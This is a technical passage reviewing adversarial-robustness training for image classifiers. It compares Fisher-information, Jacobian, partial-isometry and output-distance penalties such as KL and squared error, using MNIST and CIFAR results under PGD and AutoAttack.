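With ten classes, the trace is at most nine times the largest eigenvalue. Computing the trace exactly takes one gradient per class, and training requires differentiating those gradients again with respect to the weights.

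### The loss that Shen and colleagues used

Shen and colleagues avoid this cost with a second simplification. They replace $G(x)$ with the Fisher matrix $G_s$, which treats the $K$ softmax probabilities themselves as the parameters. The derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to $p_i$ is $1/p_i$, and its derivatives with respect to the other probabilities are zero, so

$$\operatorname{tr} G_s = \sum_i p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_i^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

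The training loss is the original loss plus $\mu\sum_i 1/p_i$, where $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. It costs almost nothing to compute.

Unfortunately, the simplification removes the part of the matrix that depends on the image. If $J_p$ is the Jacobian of the probabilities, then $G(x) = J_p^\top G_s J_p$. Shen and colleagues drop $J_p$, so the penalty no longer measures how quickly the output changes with the input. With two classes and a logit gap $h$, the two traces are

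$$\operatorname{tr} G(x) = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla h\|^2, \qquad \operatorname{tr} G_s = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

If $\nabla h$ stays the same, lowering the second raises the first, so the method's penalty works against its stated aim unless the logits also become less sensitive to the image.

The penalty discourages confident predictions, since it is smallest when all the classes are equally likely. With ten classes and $\mu=0.02$, cross-entropy plus the penalty is lowest when the correct class has a probability of only about 0.31 and each of the others has 0.077. Shen and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, which trains a network on labels that give every class some probability. They conclude that overconfident predictions are vulnerable, whereas Zhang and colleagues conclude from $G(x)$ that confident predictions are stable. Confidence makes $G_s$ large and $G(x)$ small, but neither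 matrix alone gives the distance to the boundary.

### Results for the confidence penalty

Shen and colleagues tested their loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, mostly with the one-step eigenvector attack of Zhao and colleagues. The attack fooled networks trained with this loss less often on all three datasets. On MNIST, with $\mu=0.022$, it succeeded on fewer than 10% of images even when the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 6, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.8%.

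Other one-step attacks of the same length fooled a network with nearly the same $\mu$ more than 60% of the time. The eigenvector attack's low success rate therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

They also ran nine attacks that look for small perturbations, and all nine needed larger ones against the new MNIST network. For PGD, the average $\ell_\infty$ size rose from 0.073 to 0.110, and for the Carlini–Wagner attack, the reported $\ell_2$ distance rose from 0.00145 to 0.00204. The Carlini–Wagner figures are probably mean squared changes per pixel. They can't be ordinary Euclidean lengths, since 0.00145 is less than half a grey level in a single pixel. If they are mean squared changes, the Euclidean length rose from about 1.07 to 1.26, an increase of 19% rather than 41%.

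These experiments don't test whether shrinking $G(x)$ improves robustness, because the loss doesn't directly shrink it. They also predate AutoAttack.

### Lowering the true trace by becoming confident

A penalty on the trace of $G(x)$ itself has a different flaw, because a network can lower the trace by saturating its softmax outputs. If the network classifies all its training images correctly, multiplying its logits by a large enough number brings both the trace and the cross-entropy loss on those images as close to zero as we like, without moving the decision boundary.

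Training with the penalty might not reach large logits, because the trace rises before it falls as their scale grows. Take the linear classifier with an image at distance 1 from its boundary, and suppose that training starts with the scale $s$ of the logits near zero and can change only $s$, which does not move the boundary. If the penalty weight is below about 0.77, $s$ grows without limit. With a weight of 2, $s$ stops at 0.43, where the correct class has a probability of 0.61.

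Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, arrive at the two-class trace formula for a two-valued feature, and note that the penalty encourages confident predictions as well as small weights. Their method builds on the information bottleneck, which learns a random feature $T$ that keeps information about the label $Y$ while discarding much of the input $X$. They add a Fisher term and minimise

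$$-I(T;Y) + \gamma\, I(T;X) + \beta\,\Phi(T|X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable carries about another, and $\Phi(T|X)$ is the trace of the Fisher matrix of $T$, averaged over inputs. If $T$ is a label drawn from a softmax output, $\Phi$ is the average trace of $G(x)$. Pensia and colleagues prove that limiting $\Phi$ also limits $I(T;X)$, so robust features can retain only limited detail about the image.

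The loophole disappears if the feature is $T = AX$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Then $\Phi(T|X)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$, with no factor like $p(1-p)$, so penalising it is ordinary $\ell_2$ regularisation. The KL divergence between the features at $x$ and at $x+\delta$ is exactly $\frac{1}{2}\|A\delta\|^2$, however large $\delta$ is. Scaling up $A$ raises the penalty, and rescaling $T$ after adding the noise leaves $\Phi$ unchanged. The problem therefore comes from applying the Fisher term to softmax probabilities, not from Fisher information itself.

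Pensia and colleagues report more robust classifiers on synthetic and real data, but their experiments also predate AutoAttack.

### Penalties on the Jacobian alone

Another way to remove the factor is to penalise the logits' Jacobian $J$ directly. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use its Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared lengths of the logit gradients:

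$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_k \|\nabla_x z_k\|^2.$$

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate $\|J\|_F^2$ without computing a gradient for every class. They draw a random unit vector $v$ and compute the gradient of $v\cdot z$. The squared length of this gradient, multiplied by $K$, equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average. They found that one random vector per training step was enough to suppress the norm, according to *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

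A bound on the loss under attack helps explain why the penalty omits the probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is the corner of the correct class, and its length is at most $\sqrt{2}$. To first order, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can therefore raise the loss by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon\,\|J\|_F$. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses this constant to justify a Jacobian penalty whose weight grows with $\varepsilon$. A confident, correct prediction has a much shorter $p - e_y$, but the bound uses $\sqrt{2}$ regardless, so a network can't lower the penalty by saturating.

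A network can lower the Jacobian penalty by shrinking its logits, but this raises the cross-entropy loss. To keep both low, it needs a large logit gap with a small gradient. The ratio of the gap to the gradient's norm is the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, so the penalty favors boundaries farther from the data. However, the Jacobian penalty also applies to changes that add the same amount to every logit, which the Fisher matrix ignores because they leave the softmax output unchanged.

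### Preserving lengths instead of shrinking them

Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, argue that shrinking every eigenvalue as far as possible may harm accuracy more than necessary, and they calculate how small the eigenvalues need to be. Let $d$ be the Fisher–Rao distance from the output at $x$ to the nearest tie, and let $\varepsilon$ be the attacker's Euclidean budget. As in the earlier guarantee, the decision is safe if each input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ can be reached from $x$ by a path of Fisher length less than $d$.

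This condition is correct but intractable for a neural network, so they simplify it in three steps:

1. Check only infinitesimal steps at $x$. The condition becomes $\lambda_{\max}(G) \le d^2/\varepsilon^2$.
2. Assume that $G(x)$ has its full rank of $K-1$.
3. Replace the inequality with an equality, so that all $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues equal $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

After the third step, every small change to the image at right angles to the kernel of $G(x)$ moves the output by $d/\varepsilon$ times the change's Euclidean length. The map from image to output is then a partial isometry, up to a constant factor. An isometry preserves lengths, and this one is partial because changes in the kernel still have length zero. Robustness requires only that the output move by at most this much, but Shi-Garrier and colleagues found that enforcing equality made networks more robust in practice.

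To write this as a penalty, let $M$ be a matrix with $K-1$ rows for which $\|M\delta\|$ is the Fisher length of a small step $\delta$. Then $G = M^\top M$, and the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{(K-1)^2}\left\|MM^\top - \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}I\right\|_F.$$

The first step loses the guarantee, as Shi-Garrier and colleagues acknowledge for perturbations of arbitrary size. The failure can be large even for a linear classifier. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 5.6, as in their MNIST experiments, and that a linear two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999. The logit gap is 9.21 and $d$ is 1.55, so the target eigenvalue is 0.077. Since $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0001, the gap has to change by about 28 per unit of distance to meet this target. The penalty at $x$ is then zero, although the boundary is only 0.33 away, 17 times closer than the condition requires.

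Their program also overestimates $d$ because it uses the distance from the output to the centre of the simplex, where all classes tie. A tie between two classes is usually much closer. For a certain prediction among ten classes, the centre is 2.50 away and the nearest tie is 1.57 away. For a split of 0.51 and 0.49 between two classes, these distances are 2.21 and 0.02. The overestimate allows the output to move too far, especially for images already close to the boundary. The exact distance depends only on the two largest probabilities, so it would be just as easy to compute.

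### How each penalty responds to the scale of the logits

The table shows how the four penalties change with the scale of the linear classifier's logits when its boundary stays at distance 1. The two logits are negatives of each other, and the partial isometry penalty uses $\varepsilon=1$.

| Scale $s$ | Trace of $G(x)$ | Shen and colleagues | Jacobian, $\Vert J\Vert_F^2$ | Partial isometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
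| 1 | 0.197 | 5.09 | 0.5 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 9.52 | 2 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 150 | 12.5 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 22,028 | 50 | 2.42 |

Only the trace of $G(x)$ rewards saturation. The other three favour small logits, which the cross-entropy loss opposes. Partial isometry avoids rewarding saturation because it penalises eigenvalues far below the target. But a network can raise those eigenvalues by making its logits steeper instead of becoming less confident, which leads to the failure in the previous example.

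With two classes, dividing the trace by $p(1-p)$ would also close the loophole, but it would leave $\|\nabla h\|^2$, a penalty on the gradient of the logit gap with no Fisher weighting.

### Partial isometry under attack

Shi-Garrier and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST with AutoAttack, averaging over ten runs. The limits are 1.5 for $\ell_2$ and 0.15 for $\ell_\infty$. (The article prints them the wrong way round, but the first author's thesis, Shi-Garrier (2024), *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine avec Applications à la Prédiction*, has them in the right order.)

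| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.01% | 35.70% | 10.38% |
| Shen and colleagues | 98.84% | 1.68% | 0.03% |
| Distillation | 98.81% | 35.35% | 9.63% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95% | 38.74% | 13.30% |
| Partial isometry | 96.51% | 43.38% | 22.15% |
| Adversarial training | 98.98% | 73.34% | 95.43% |

The penalty of Shen and colleagues made the network much less robust than it was with no defence. A different penalty weight might have worked better, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method suppresses the cause of adversarial examples.

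Partial isometry raised accuracy by 8 points under the $\ell_2$ attack and 12 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Saturation is unlikely to explain these gains, because AutoAttack includes attacks that don't depend on the scale of the logits. Adversarial training still did far better, even under the $\ell_2$ attack, although only partial isometry was designed to resist attacks of that kind.

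Shi-Garrier and colleagues claim an advantage over adversarial training for large perturbations. Under 40-step PGD, accuracy fell to 50% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.325 for the adversarially trained network and 0.4 for partial isometry. However, each step changed a pixel by only 0.01, so 40 steps could move it at most 0.4 from its starting point, and the attack could barely use the larger limits. The comparison also counted only images that each network classified correctly without an attack, so it left out the difference in clean accuracy between 98.8% and 94.0%. AutoAttack at those larger limits would be a better test.

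The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker. Shi-Garrier and colleagues ran PGD on a separate, undefended DenseNet-121 and tested the defended networks on the resulting images, instead of attacking each network directly.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Transferred PGD, 4/255 | Transferred PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.93% | 2.49% | 0.47% |
| Shen and colleagues | 89.98% | 9.74% | 4.05% |
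| Jacobian penalty | 86.17% | 8.56% | 3.66% |
| Partial isometry | 76.86% | 40.17% | 39.68% |
| Adversarial training (FGSM) | 80.78% | 68.82% | 66.61% |

Partial isometry easily beats the other penalties here, but its clean accuracy is 16 points below the undefended network's. This contradicts the article's conclusion that the method doesn't harm accuracy. Doubling the perturbation limit lowered its robust accuracy by only half a point, which suggests that the transferred images weren't exploiting the defended network's weaknesses. An attack that used that network's gradients could produce very different results.

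Training with the penalty on MNIST took almost six times as long as ordinary training, but somewhat less time than adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

It is also unclear how much the Fisher metric contributes. Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, preserve ordinary Euclidean distances between images of the same class as they pass through the network. On MNIST, this improved robustness to FGSM and PGD, but the strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy from 97.0% to 88.2%. A later version of the paper adds CIFAR-10, where robustness to FGSM rose with the penalty but clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 25.4% at the strongest setting. Neither team ran a fair comparison, which would apply the partial isometry penalty with and without the Fisher metric, at equal clean accuracy, and test both with AutoAttack.

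### The Fisher–Rao norm of the weights

The Fisher–Rao norm that Yin and Ruan use is defined on a different space, that of the network's weights. It measures the size of the weights by how strongly they affect the network's output, and serves as a measure of the network's complexity. Yin and Ruan use it to bound the Rademacher complexity of a simple ReLU network, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Their method, Logit-Oriented Adversarial Training, adds a regulariser based on this analysis to existing forms of adversarial training, including TRADES. They report better results with negligible extra computation. They aim to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes, so their results don't show whether shrinking $G(x)$ at the training images makes a network robust.

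## How much the choice of output distance matters

TRADES and FIRE differ only in the distance they use, and other distances can be substituted in the loss. Researchers have tried squared differences between logits, squared differences between probabilities, and modified versions of KL. Most reported gains are about one percentage point of robust accuracy. One claimed gain was far larger, but it did not hold under a stronger attack.

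### How hard each distance pushes

In the earlier two-class example, the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to $q$. The table shows each penalty's slope with respect to the logit gap, which determines how strongly the penalty pushes the perturbed output back. All the penalties have weight 1. "Squared error" is the squared Euclidean distance between the probabilities.

| $q$ | Squared error | KL | Squared Fisher–Rao | Squared centred-logit |
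|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 4.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 6.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 9.10 |

Changing a distance's weight multiplies its whole column by the same factor, so it can't remove the differences in shape. Between a tie and a confident mistake at $q=0.001$, the push from squared error falls by 99% and the push from Fisher–Rao by 83%, while the push from KL more than doubles and the push from the logit distance quadruples. The choice of distance therefore partly determines how strong the push is on images where the attack succeeds easily.

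### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the squared Euclidean distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. This is almost the squared centred-logit distance. If the logits change by $\Delta z$, with average change $m$ and centred part $\Delta z_c$, then

$$\|\Delta z\|^2 = \|\Delta z_c\|^2 + K m^2.$$

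The last term penalises adding the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities.

The method also differs from TRADES in its attack. TRADES searches for the image whose output is furthest from the clean output. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues instead used targeted attacks, which push the image towards a particular wrong class.

On ImageNet, adversarial training alone classified 3.9% of attacked images correctly, and adding the logit penalty raised this to 27.9%. The gains on two smaller datasets were about 3 points. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, with at most 10 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Training on ImageNet took about six days with 53 graphics cards, three of them backups.

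Kannan and colleagues also tried pairing random *clean* images, usually from different classes, and were surprised that this gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on a dataset of house numbers. Making the logits of a 3 resemble those of a 7 can't teach a network which changes to ignore, but it does make the logits smaller. They suspected this, and found that penalising the size of the logits worked even better on MNIST. Since shrinking the logits can weaken an attack without moving the decision boundary, some of this robustness may have been illusory. A critique from the same year is titled *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018).

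### The re-evaluation

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps at the same limit of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. In plots, the loss around some test images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

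Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published numbers came from different, unreleased networks. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure. But a 10-step attack is weak support for that figure, since testing the released network properly required a longer attack.

This failure is weak evidence against the logit distance itself. The gap between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta z\|$, so if the top logit leads by 5, the logits have to move at least 3.5 before the decision changes. A network whose logits moved less than this throughout the ball would be robust. Either the training attack missed the images where the logits moved furthest, or the gaps were so small that a short move changed the decision.

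Engstrom and colleagues point out two departures from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues: a loss on clean images and the use of targeted attacks during training. TRADES also has a loss on clean images and remains robust under AutoAttack, so the targeted attacks are more likely to be the problem. They push an image toward one wrong class instead of finding the worst-case change.

### Should the output stay constant?

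All these penalties favour an output that stays the same throughout the ball. Pang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that this is the wrong goal. Suppose a blurry photograph $x$ has a true probability of 0.8 of showing a cat, and a slightly blurrier version $x'$ has a true probability of 0.6. A classifier that outputs exactly these probabilities is as good as possible. But the usual robust error compares the output at $x'$ with the true probability at $x$, so it penalises this classifier for the difference between 0.6 and 0.8.

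Let $r(x)$ be the true distribution over classes at $x$. Pang and colleagues replace the usual robust error with one that compares each output with the truth at the same point:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} D\big(r(x'),\,p(x')\big)\right], \qquad R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} D\big(r(x),\,p(x')\big)\right].$$

The true distribution has a new error of zero. Unfortunately, an attack on this error needs to know how $r$ changes between $x$ and $x'$, and a dataset gives only one label for each image. If $D$ is a metric, the triangle inequality offers a way round this:

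$$D\big(r(x'),p(x')\big) \le D\big(r(x'),r(x)\big) + D\big(r(x),p(x')\big).$$

Taking the worst case over the ball and averaging over images gives $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$, where $C$ is the average of the largest distance between $r(x)$ and $r(x')$. Since $C$ doesn't depend on the network, lowering the usual error also lowers this upper bound on the new error.

A similar argument gives $R_{\text{new}} \ge |R_{\text{usual}} - C|$. Once the usual error falls below $C$, lowering it further raises this lower bound. Pang and colleagues suggest that this explains why adversarial training overfits. In a toy problem with one input number, $C$ was about 0.12, and the new error began to rise when the usual error reached roughly that value.

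Pang and colleagues replaced KL because it violates the triangle inequality. But networks trained with true metrics did poorly, so they extended the theorem to increasing convex functions of a metric and chose squared error, which is not itself a metric. The squared Fisher–Rao distance is also such a function, but they didn't include it in their comparison. They also used Pinsker's inequality, $\frac{1}{2}\|p-q\|_1^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, to derive the same kind of bound for KL, so the theory gives no clear reason to expect squared error to outperform KL.

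The argument also matters only if $C$ is well above zero. If every image's label is certain and stays the same throughout the ball, then $C=0$ and the two errors are equal. There is some evidence that this isn't quite true at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) estimates from a small human study that people would classify only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the attack makes some images inconsistent with their original labels. Squared error doesn't correct those labels, since training still uses the original label for the whole ball.

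### Eight losses in adversarial training

Pang and colleagues compared eight losses on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They used ordinary adversarial training, so each loss measures the distance from the perturbed output to the label rather than to the clean output. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence from two distributions to their midpoint, and its square root is a metric. The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD at three initial learning rates.

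| Loss | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 52.16% | 52.74% | 51.13% |
| Sum of absolute differences | 43.87% | 46.77% | 47.76% |
| Largest absolute difference | 43.71% | 45.02% | 46.36% |
| Root of Jensen–Shannon | 40.08% | 41.86% | 46.49% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 51.75% | 51.85% | 49.10% |
| KL | 53.02% | 51.52% | 47.45% |
| Squared sum of absolute differences | 50.96% | 52.00% | 47.51% |
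| Squared error | 54.63% | 54.01% | 51.13% |

The first four losses are metrics, and three of them never reach 48%. Pang and colleagues explain this by arguing that KL, unlike a metric, concentrates on images the network hasn't learned. With two classes, KL's gradient with respect to the logits is about ten times as large when the correct class has probability 0.01 as when it has 0.9. The gradient of squared error is about the same in both cases, and that of Euclidean distance is about one-ninth as large in the first case. This explanation can't be complete, because Euclidean distance did almost as well as KL.

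The second and third rows use the same loss up to a factor of 2. When one of the two distributions puts all its probability on the label $y$, the sum of absolute differences is $2(1-p_y)$ and the largest difference is $1-p_y$. Doubling a loss changes the size of the training steps and the loss's strength relative to weight decay (a separate penalty on large weights), but not which outputs have lower loss. Even so, the two rows differ by up to 1.75 points of robust accuracy, and clean accuracy at the middle learning rate was 64.88% for one and 59.75% for the other. Differences of this size can evidently come from the scale of the loss and chance.

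### Squared error under AutoAttack

For a test under AutoAttack, Pang and colleagues gave squared error and KL different learning rates and trained five networks for each setting.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
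| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |

In adversarial training, squared error raised robust accuracy by about a point and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. In TRADES, the gain was mostly in clean accuracy. Capping the loss on each image added another 0.1 to 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

Both TRADES rows use a penalty weight of 6, but squared error is never larger than KL, so its penalty can be weaker at the same weight. In Pang and colleagues' version of TRADES, switching to squared error also changes the clean loss, which further alters the balance between that loss and the penalty. A weaker penalty usually raises clean accuracy, and this comparison includes no KL network with a lower weight.

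Their larger experiment has the same problem. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. An earlier network trained on the same generated images without squared error had 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% robust accuracy.

| Squared error, penalty weight | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
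| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

At the usual TRADES weight of 6, squared error barely changes robust accuracy and adds 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Lowering the weight to 3 adds another 2 points of clean accuracy. KL might benefit from a lower weight too, so it isn't clear how much of the total gain belongs to squared error. (In its favour, these networks trained for half as many epochs as the earlier one.)

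### Splitting KL into two terms

In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) kept KL but split its gradient into parts. Let $z$ and $p$ be the logits and probabilities at the clean image, $z'$ and $q$ those at the perturbed image, and $\delta_i = z_i - z'_i$.

1. The perturbed logits enter $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ only through $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$, a cross-entropy with $p$ in place of the label. Its derivative with respect to $z'_j$ is $q_j - p_j$.
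2. For the clean logits, $\log(p_i/q_i)$ equals $\delta_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every class. Differentiating the softmax then gives $p_j\sum_k p_k(\delta_j-\delta_k)$ as the derivative with respect to $z_j$.
3. The expression in step 2 is also the derivative of $\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}(\delta_j-\delta_k)^2$, if we treat the weights $w_{jk}=p_jp_k$ and the perturbed logits as constants.

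KL therefore has the same gradients as

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,(\delta_j-\delta_k)^2}_{\text{moves only } z}\;\;\underbrace{-\sum_j p_j\log q_j}_{\text{moves only } z'}.$$

The first term is half the variance of $\delta$ under $p$. This equals half the squared length of the change in logits under the Fisher metric at the clean output, if we apply the small-step formula to a large step.

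The missing gradient is the first term's gradient with respect to the perturbed logits. Its absence matters most in knowledge distillation, where a student network copies a teacher. The teacher's logits take the place of $z$ and are fixed, so the first term has no effect on training. In TRADES, one network produces both outputs, so both terms already affect its weights.

Cui and colleagues restore the gradient by letting the first term move $z'$ as well. In the two-class example with a clean probability of 0.9, this adds 0.20 to KL's slope of 0.40 at a tie, and 0.82 to its slope of 0.90 at $q=0.001$. The restored gradient thus strengthens the penalty, especially for confident mistakes.

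### What restoring the gradient gained

In *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test the method's two other changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, starting from an improved version of TRADES. One change, "smoother weights", raises each $w_{jk}$ to the power 0.4. The other, "class averages", computes the weights from the average output for the image's true class, because the output for a single image may be wrong.

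| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Two-term form with the same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Gradient restored | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Smoother weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows are mathematically equivalent, so their differences of 0.33 and 0.09 points give a rough idea of the noise. Restoring the gradient gained 0.22 points of robust accuracy, which is not much more than the noise. In distillation on ImageNet, where the first term had been inactive, restoring the gradient raised accuracy from 71.03% to 71.60%.

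The smoother weights increased robust accuracy the most, by 1.28 points. The 2024 paper had no separate row for them and attributed the whole 1.49-point improvement after the restored gradient to class averages. The newer table has the same final result, but most of the robustness gain comes before the class averages are added.

Smoothing weakens the Fisher weighting. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their weight is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even split. Raising both weights to the power 0.4 gives 0.16 and 0.57, so the ratio between them falls from 25 to 3.6. At power 0, every weight is 1 and the first term becomes $K/2$ times the squared centred-logit distance. The largest gain in robustness thus came from moving part of the loss away from the Fisher metric and towards the distance behind logit pairing, this time alongside a cross-entropy term. (Anyone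 repeating this should check the code, since the paper's formulas disagree about whether the exponent is $\gamma$ or $\gamma/2$.)

Tuning the weight of either term, or the exponent, also changed robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the final method uses the best value from each test. These values give the squared term four times the weight of the cross-entropy term, whereas plain KL weights them equally. Still, every setting tested beat the KL baseline on both clean and robust accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the shape of the loss matters, though it would be stronger if the baseline had been tuned the same way.

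The cleanest comparison replaces only the KL loss in an existing training program that uses generated images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75% and clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.37% and clean accuracy from 72.58% to 73.65%. The team that proposed the replacement loss reported these results, which are averages over three runs.

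### More data and larger networks

Croce and colleagues list the accuracy of the robust networks downloadable from RobustBench. The table shows some of these CIFAR-10 results alongside those from changing the output distance. WRN stands for WideResNet, and the numbers after it give the depth and width multiplier.

| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| KL to squared error (TRADES, ResNet-18) | 49.14% | 49.44% |
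| KL to generalised KL (WRN-28-10, generated images) | 67.31% | 67.75% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 (extra data) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 (generated images) | 67.31% | 70.69% |
| No extra data to extra data (WRN-70-16) | 57.14% | 65.87% |

The last three rows compare networks from the same paper, but other training details may differ. Even so, the differences are large. Extra data added nearly 9 points, and a larger network added more than 3. Size seems to help much less without extra data. In the paper used for the last row, a WRN-34-20 trained without extra data reached 56.82%, only 0.32 points below the much larger WRN-70-16.

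Weight averaging is harder to assess. Training keeps a running average of the network's weights, and researchers test the averaged network. In Pang and colleagues' larger experiment, each update kept 99.5% of the old average and added 0.5% of the current weights. They took the recipe from the earlier work they compare against, so averaging probably doesn't explain their gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much averaging contributes.

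### The top of the leaderboard

The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 does not list the training loss. Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads with 73.71% robust accuracy, which they attribute in their abstract to compute-efficient scaling rather than a new output distance. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds a component to that network after training, so the training loss is the same. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that scaling will slowly bring robust accuracy to a plateau near 90%, but say that beating their own result by a wide margin this way is impractical.

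Networks trained with KL can clearly rank near the top. The WRN-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Cui and colleagues used that paper's training program but replaced its KL loss. A network from the same paper also leads the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, with 42.66%. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained with the generalised KL loss is just ahead of the paper's network of the same size and 3 points behind its larger one.

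### What a one-point difference can mean

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If two networks under attack get different results on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.3 points. A gain of 0.44 points is hard to distinguish from luck in the choice of test images, while a gain of a full point is probably real for that pair of networks.

A real difference in robust accuracy can still come from tuning rather than from the distance. In the test of eight losses, changing only the learning rate changed KL's robust accuracy by 5.6 points. In Picot and colleagues' experiments, TRADES gained more from its own training settings than FIRE did from its distance. Changing the penalty weight moved Pang and colleagues' results by a point.

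The distances that performed badly give the strongest evidence that the choice of distance matters. Changing the learning rate did not bring the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence within 6 points of KL's best result. Among the losses that train well, the case is strongest for the smoother weights, because they improved both clean and robust accuracy. The case for squared error or the Fisher–Rao distance over a well-tuned KL is weaker.

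The advantage of a new distance also seems to shrink as training data grows. The generalised loss beat KL by 1.62 points on CIFAR-100 without extra images and by 0.54 with 50 million generated ones, although the networks differed. On CIFAR-10, FIRE's lead fell from about 1 point to 0.28.
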